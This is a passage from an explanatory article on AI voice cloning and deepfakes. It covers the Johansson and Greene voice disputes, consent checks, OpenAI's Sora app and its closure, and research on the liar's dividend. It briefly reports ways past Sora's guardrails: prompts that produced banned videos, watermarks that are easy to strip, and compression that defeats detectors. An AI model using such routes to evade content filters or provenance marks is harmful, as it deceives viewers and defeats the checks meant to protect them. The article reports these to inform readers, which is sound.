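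The distinction matters a lot for copyright, which protects recordings and not voices. It matters less for the right of publicity, the right under US state law to control the commercial use of one's name and likeness. The leading case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1988. Ford wanted the singer Bette Midler for its advertisements, and when she declined, it hired someone else to imitate her. Ford had a licence for the song and told the substitute to "sound as much as possible like" Midler's record, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), which reviews the case.

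Imitating a recorded performance, however exactly, doesn't infringe copyright, but Midler still won. The appeals court called a voice "more personal than any work of authorship" and held that a company wrongs a singer when it deliberately imitates her distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. Ford did this without copying a recording of Midler, so the same principle can apply to both a voice clone and a hired impressionist.

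Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told the *Post* that Johansson might have a strong case on this precedent. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, said a jury would probably have to assess whether people could identify Sky as Johansson. He said Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI, and asked, "Why are you reaching out to her two days before?"

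The case differs from Midler's in that Ford hired its singer after Midler refused and told the singer to imitate her. OpenAI hired its actress before speaking to Johansson and, if the records are complete, did not name anyone for her to imitate. Johansson's better argument would have been about May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated Sky and Altman invited the comparison with her film. She is not known to have sued, so no court has had to decide whether promoting a resemblance is enough for liability when the casting was innocent.

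### David Greene's suit and the NO FAKES Act

In a similar dispute, David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in a California state court on 23 January 2026. An old colleague had heard NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns a user's documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. In autumn 2024 the colleague wrote to Greene that he was "probably the 148th person to ask" whether Greene had licensed his voice to Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

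Fadel (2026), not Allyn, interviewed Greene for NPR in *Former 'Morning Edition' host accuses Google of stealing his voice for AI product*, and told listeners that Google supports NPR financially. Greene told her that he recognised his phrasing and emphasis as well as his voice. Google called the claim baseless and said it had hired a professional actor. OpenAI gave essentially the same answer about Sky.

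Greene argues in his complaint, Boies Schiller Flexner's *Greene v. Google* (2026), that his voice could not be in the podcasts unless Google had trained on it. In the Arizona State results, several actresses sounded as much like Sky as Johansson did, which is a good reason to distrust that inference. Greene also cites an unnamed forensic analysis that gave 53% to 60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. If that figure is a probability, it is only slightly better than even odds. Greene has a more promising fallback claim, the kind Midler won on, that Google deliberately made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used".

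Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copied recordings, so federal copyright law displaced his state claims. In July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer returned it to state court. He reasoned that the claims concerned what NotebookLM produces rather than what Google fed into it, and that a recording can fix a performance but not a whole voice. Google objected that Midler's imitator had been human, but Breyer replied that the precedent covers voice imitation generally, and that Greene's claims were "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor."

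His order decided only which court would hear the case. In October a state judge overruled Google's demurrer, as Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. A demurrer argues that a suit should fail even if everything it alleges is true, so Greene's suit can proceed, but he has not yet had to prove that Google imitated him. Google and Meta are also fighting suits by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

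Johansson had ended her statement to Allyn by calling for legislation. According to Donaldson (2026), the main federal proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and make those who produce or distribute unauthorised replicas liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, said AI should not give scammers "a free pass", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September, her fellow Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). People in Greene's position still depend on state law. Even with a federal right, a court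 would have to decide whether a voice like Sky is a replica of Johansson's or another woman's voice.

### Consent checks in cloning products

Most people who fear a voice clone depend more on the guardrails that companies build into cloning tools than on lawsuits, which are little use against anonymous scammers. Earlier in 2024, Allyn's colleague Dara Kerr reported in *Even OpenAI says its new voice cloning tool has major potential for misuse* that OpenAI's Voice Engine needs only 15 seconds of audio, while older systems needed eight hours to make a poor copy. OpenAI was letting only a few people use the tool, and only in a specific way. Hany Farid told Kerr that this was not enough, because the company was still developing harmful technology for profit.

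Other companies were less restrictive. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four let its researchers "easily create" a clone from publicly available audio. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* reports that these four had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had consented or of limiting users to their own voices. It also describes how the Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn got a call from someone posing as his son, who tearfully said he was in jail after a car accident. Schildhorn nearly sent money, but his real son phoned before he did.

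Consumer Reports recommended that companies watermark AI audio and require a unique spoken consent statement. A company can ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, then compare that voice with the sample the user wants to clone. Someone who has only old recordings of the target would fail this check, unless they first cloned the voice with a less strict product and had the clone read the sentence.

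Sky would have passed a consent check, because the actress who recorded it had agreed. To catch a resemblance to someone else, a company would have to compare each new voice with a list of famous ones and reject any that came too close. The Arizona State figures can be used to estimate roughly how many actresses this would exclude. If the limit were strict enough to reject Sky, each famous actress on the list would rule out about 2% of other actresses. With fifty names on the list and no overlap beyond chance, only about 36% of actresses (0.98 to the power of 50) would pass. Real overlap would make the loss smaller, but many women would still lose work because of their natural voices.

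## OpenAI's Sora app and deepfakes made for entertainment

On 30 September 2025, sixteen months after the dispute over Sky, OpenAI released Sora, an app that invited ordinary people to provide their own faces and voices. It was available by invitation only to iPhone users in the United States and Canada, and by 10 October it was the most downloaded iPhone app. Allyn wrote two stories about it that month.

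### How Sora worked

A user typed a description of a scene, and Sora returned a ten-second video with matching speech and sound. To appear in videos, users first recorded a short clip in the app, speaking and showing their face from several angles. The app used the clip to verify who they were and to copy their likeness. OpenAI called the copy a "cameo" and later renamed it a "character". According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), users decided who else could use their likeness, and could see and delete any video that included it, even other people's drafts.

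The videos appeared in a feed like TikTok's, but everything in it was made with AI. By default, the feed favoured videos from people the user followed and videos that might inspire the user to make their own. The videos could entertain viewers there without fooling them. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of comments on Sora, describes users as "amateur critics" who admired the physics of a splash or pointed out what looked wrong.

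But users could download a video and post it elsewhere, where viewers lacked that context. For those viewers, OpenAI relied on a moving watermark and C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signature inside the file that records its origin. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company also kept its own search tools for tracing a video back to Sora.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app also blocked videos of real people, including public figures, unless they had consented by making a cameo. Software checked each prompt beforehand and each video afterwards. OpenAI tested these filters with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them, and they stopped 95.5% of attempts to make banned political persuasion videos. OpenAI published no score for impersonation, although it named misuse of likeness as a main risk. It said that some deception depends on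 context that software can't easily judge, and that the watermark and metadata were meant to help in such cases.

Geoff Brumfiel of NPR's science desk tried the Sora app in its first days and found its guardrails somewhat loose. In NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025), published on 3 October, he reported that the app readily produced a video of President Richard Nixon telling Americans on television that the moon landing was fake. It also made a video of a drone attack on a power plant, which seemed to break OpenAI's rules on violence.

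### "A publicist and a distribution deal"

Allyn's first story, *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025), takes its headline from Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok. Allyn cites online safety experts who argue that OpenAI had turned deepfakes into a toy and that recommendation systems were spreading them across TikTok and Instagram. Joke deepfakes were common early in the Ukraine war, but their makers needed some skill and had to find their own audience. Sora removed both obstacles, and Soderberg-Rivkin expected it to mark the point when deepfakes became normal online.

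Aaron Rodericks, head of trust and safety at the social network Bluesky, worried that the same ease would help people with worse motives. He said a false story about an immigrant or a politician used to circulate as a rumour, but now anyone could turn it into "believable video proof". Both he and Soderberg-Rivkin expected somebody to release a similar app with no safety rules. Rodericks thought people would use it to make child sexual abuse material that existing detection systems miss, and governments would use it to make fake news broadcasts.

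None of the three former OpenAI employees Allyn interviewed was surprised by the launch, given investor pressure for another success like ChatGPT. One feared that rivals would "bend the rules to stay competitive" and that protections would weaken over time. Another, an engineer, thought the release was the right business decision even if it damaged people's shared sense of reality: "You can't stop progress. If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have."

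The engineer was right that OpenAI had rivals. Meta had just introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI videos, and Google had a video generator called Veo 3. But Google designed Veo 3 to avoid the likenesses of celebrities and historical figures, according to Tom's Guide, and most other AI video generators had similarly strict limits, as did OpenAI's first Sora model. The engineer's argument therefore applies to releasing a realistic video generator, which several companies had already done, but not to letting users put dead celebrities in the videos, which caused many of the complaints. And if every company reasons as the engineer did, together they create the competition that each uses as an excuse.

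The other employee's prediction came partly true. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people and said every video carried a visible watermark. By the following March, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photos of family and friends after declaring that those people had consented, and only "many" videos carried the visible mark. The new rule relied on the uploader's word, whereas a cameo required its subject to sit for a recording. OpenAI said it applied stricter filters to videos made from photos and always watermarked them when they were shared. While it loosened the rules for users' friends and family, OpenAI had already made celebrities harder to depict, after pressure from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

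Allyn also asked whether viewers would tire of AI video and push platforms to ban it. Soderberg-Rivkin thought a ban was unlikely and would be unenforceable, because AI content was becoming too hard to detect.

Later tests mostly support her on detection. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, found that the Sora watermark was easy to remove and that, without it, three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's own, failed to recognise Sora videos in 78% to 95% of attempts. Many specialised detectors rely on a pattern in the fine detail of a generated frame, but social media sites discard fine detail when they compress a video. In an example in *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), ten rounds of compression removed most of this pattern and left the AI frame looking more like a real one.

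Still, an incomplete ban can be useful. A platform that removed only videos with intact watermarks and metadata would clear out a lot of the casual material that, by Allyn's account, people were fed up with. But viewers might then trust whatever remained, including fakes stripped of their watermarks and metadata.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the rights of the dead

On 17 October Allyn reported that OpenAI had blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. Fake videos had shown King stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*.

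OpenAI's block on public figures had not protected dead people, who can't record a cameo. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Videos of some living people also got past the block, including one that showed Sean "Diddy" Combs discussing his prison sentence.

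In a joint statement with the King estate, OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that estates should have ultimate control over the figures' likenesses. King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer and minister, replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness", according to Fortune (2025). That is a weak legal argument, because free speech protects a great deal of foolish speech. Her better argument was that her father's image was not in the public domain and that many states let heirs control it.

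OpenAI's position is also awkward. If the public has a strong interest in depicting historical figures, giving their heirs a veto protects that interest poorly, because an estate can block a serious film about a person's faults as easily as a video of him robbing a shop. The compromise settled the dispute with the King family but did not establish which depictions of the dead are acceptable.

It also fitted poorly with a promise Sam Altman had made a few days after the launch. He said OpenAI would switch rights holders from an opt-out system, in which Sora could use a likeness until someone objected, to an opt-in one, in which Sora needed permission first. Yet the policy Fortune quotes let estates request that Sora not use a likeness, which is an opt-out. It was also unclear who counted as a historical figure and whether each family would have to apply separately.

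The right of publicity can outlast the person it protects, but how long it lasts depends on the state. Allyn gave the example of California, where heirs hold the right for 70 years after a celebrity's death. If that term applied to King, who died in 1968, his heirs would hold the right until 2038. But *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review commentary on Sora, points out that some states have no right of publicity. In those states, a family might have little to rely on except OpenAI's policy.

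Allyn himself wrote in this story that Sora had taken "a shoot-first, aim-later approach to safety guardrails". He compared it to how OpenAI built ChatGPT, using copyrighted text without permission and later striking licensing deals with some publishers. The phrase is a little unfair to the cameo system, which OpenAI had clearly thought through before the launch, but it is accurate for everyone outside that system. Rival products already had the missing limits, so OpenAI knew how to build them, but it added them only after people complained.

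### Has AI video eroded trust?

Soderberg-Rivkin told NPR that she was less worried about deepfakes swinging an election than about "a baseline erosion of trust". When anything can be fake, she said, "people will stop believing everything." Allyn connected this to the liar's dividend, which he reported was more acute than ever.

A week earlier, Solomon Messing, who studies social media and politics at New York University, had told NPR's Brumfiel that few deepfakes had gained traction since the panic of a couple of years before, and that "society hasn't really decayed because of deepfakes". But he was describing a period when convincing fakes took more work, and he admitted that Sora's quality had left him nearly speechless.

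The main experiments on the liar's dividend predate Sora by several years. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five of them, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive remark. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched it on video. In the basic design, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In making that claim, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents.

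Falsely calling a written story misinformation raised support for the politician by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, a modest shift. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who claimed misinformation. The lie mostly failed against video, with no reliable gain in three of four comparisons. The exception was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment, so growing awareness may have made the excuse more believable. But the 2022 elections had just taken place, so party loyalty may also explain the result.

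Other results from the same project are evidence against the larger fear. Compared with silence, the false claims did not reduce trust in the media. They raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the liar's dividend may be the benefit politicians have always gained from denying things.

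People in power have tried the excuse that a video is AI-generated. Four weeks before Sora's launch, Donald Trump said a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his own team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press headline cited in *CivicBench* (2026).

More recent work suggests that real video has become easier to discredit than Schiff and colleagues mostly found. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe. Of the people who saw this real video without a warning, 90% judged the official guilty because of it, compared with 82% of those given a general reminder that deepfakes exist and 66% of those shown a notice wrongly calling the video a deepfake. Each group had only about 40 people, and the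 notice seemed to come from the platform rather than the accused man. In another experiment, where a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat, a false notice made no reliable difference.

The same experiments cast doubt on how well watermarks would work. Some participants were shown a notice that a confession was a deepfake before they saw it, and about half of them still judged the person guilty because of it. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the fictional setting may partly explain this, since viewers can treat a confession as true within the story.

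After OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Hany Farid went further than any of these researchers, telling Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI's Sora app may be going away*, that "every single video, every image, everything is now in doubt." In a study by Farid and his colleagues, people told real from AI-generated video about 70% of the time. They did worse on the real videos, which Brumfiel attributed to viewers no longer trusting their eyes.

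Other researchers have found the reverse. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 72% of judgements on real videos were right, against 60% on generated ones. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people recognised 64% of real clips and, on average, 57% of AI clips. The study's summary reports a bias toward assuming that clips are AI, but its averages imply that participants labelled slightly less than half of the clips as AI, when exactly half were.

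None of these tests can show that trust has eroded, because nobody gave the same test to similar people before Sora. They may also exaggerate everyday doubt. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people and concluded that merely knowing a video might be AI-generated can make passive viewers start looking for errors, which people scrolling through a feed probably don't do.

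The largest field experiment used still pictures. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes in early 2025. One group had to pick out AI-generated images and got only 28% of the answers right. The other had to say in which countries photographers had taken a set of real pictures. The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and lowered their trust in all the news sources in the survey, including the newspaper itself, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations. (In an earlier abstract Campante and colleagues put the drop at 0.1.)

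Yet the same readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer cancelled their subscriptions over five months. Campante and colleagues argue that when every source becomes less reliable, the best ones become more valuable. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public stops believing everything. But 94% of the participants already subscribed, and while heavy readers made extra visits, light readers did not change their habits. People who get their news from TikTok may have no trusted source to turn to.

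### Sora's closure and what stayed online

On 24 March 2026, one day after publishing its updated safeguards, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but that deal ended before any money changed hands. Sora had closed by 26 April.

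None of the reasons Axios reported for the closure concerned deepfakes, so it isn't evidence that the critics had persuaded OpenAI. But it weakens the engineer's claim that releasing the app was the right business decision. By the time Sora closed, people had used it to fake videos of immigration agents arresting priests, bombs falling in the Middle East and Venezuelans celebrating the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, as Brumfiel reported. Closing the app doesn't delete the copies people downloaded.

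People turned to other tools to make such videos. In August 2026, Chloe Veltman reported for NPR on fake late-night television monologues. WNYC in New York carries her story under the title *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* While Jimmy Kimmel was on his summer break, videos on social media seemed to show him mocking President Trump about that week's news. His face usually disappeared after about ten seconds, and a voice clone continued over news footage. Farid said he could often make such a clip from one image of the host, fifteen seconds of the host's voice and a script. A host who sits still and talks to the camera is easy to imitate, and real clips of Kimmel are so common online that a fake doesn't stand out.

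Deepfakes made for entertainment were already spreading before the Sora app launched. In September 2025, when ABC had suspended Jimmy Kimmel's show, LateNighter's *AI Clips of Jimmy Kimmel Are Spreading on Social Media* described crude fakes with hundreds of thousands of views. This supports the engineer's claim that others would have made such tools anyway and weakens the idea that Sora was the turning point.

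TikTok, Google and Meta told Veltman that they require labels on realistic AI content. But a fake Jon Stewart had been on TikTok for more than two months without a visible label, and Meta took down a page of fake Kimmel clips only after NPR pointed it out. On YouTube, a fake Kimmel monologue about Trump's golf had more than 230,000 views after three weeks. A viewer who believed another video was real commented, "Thank you Jimmy for speaking the truth".
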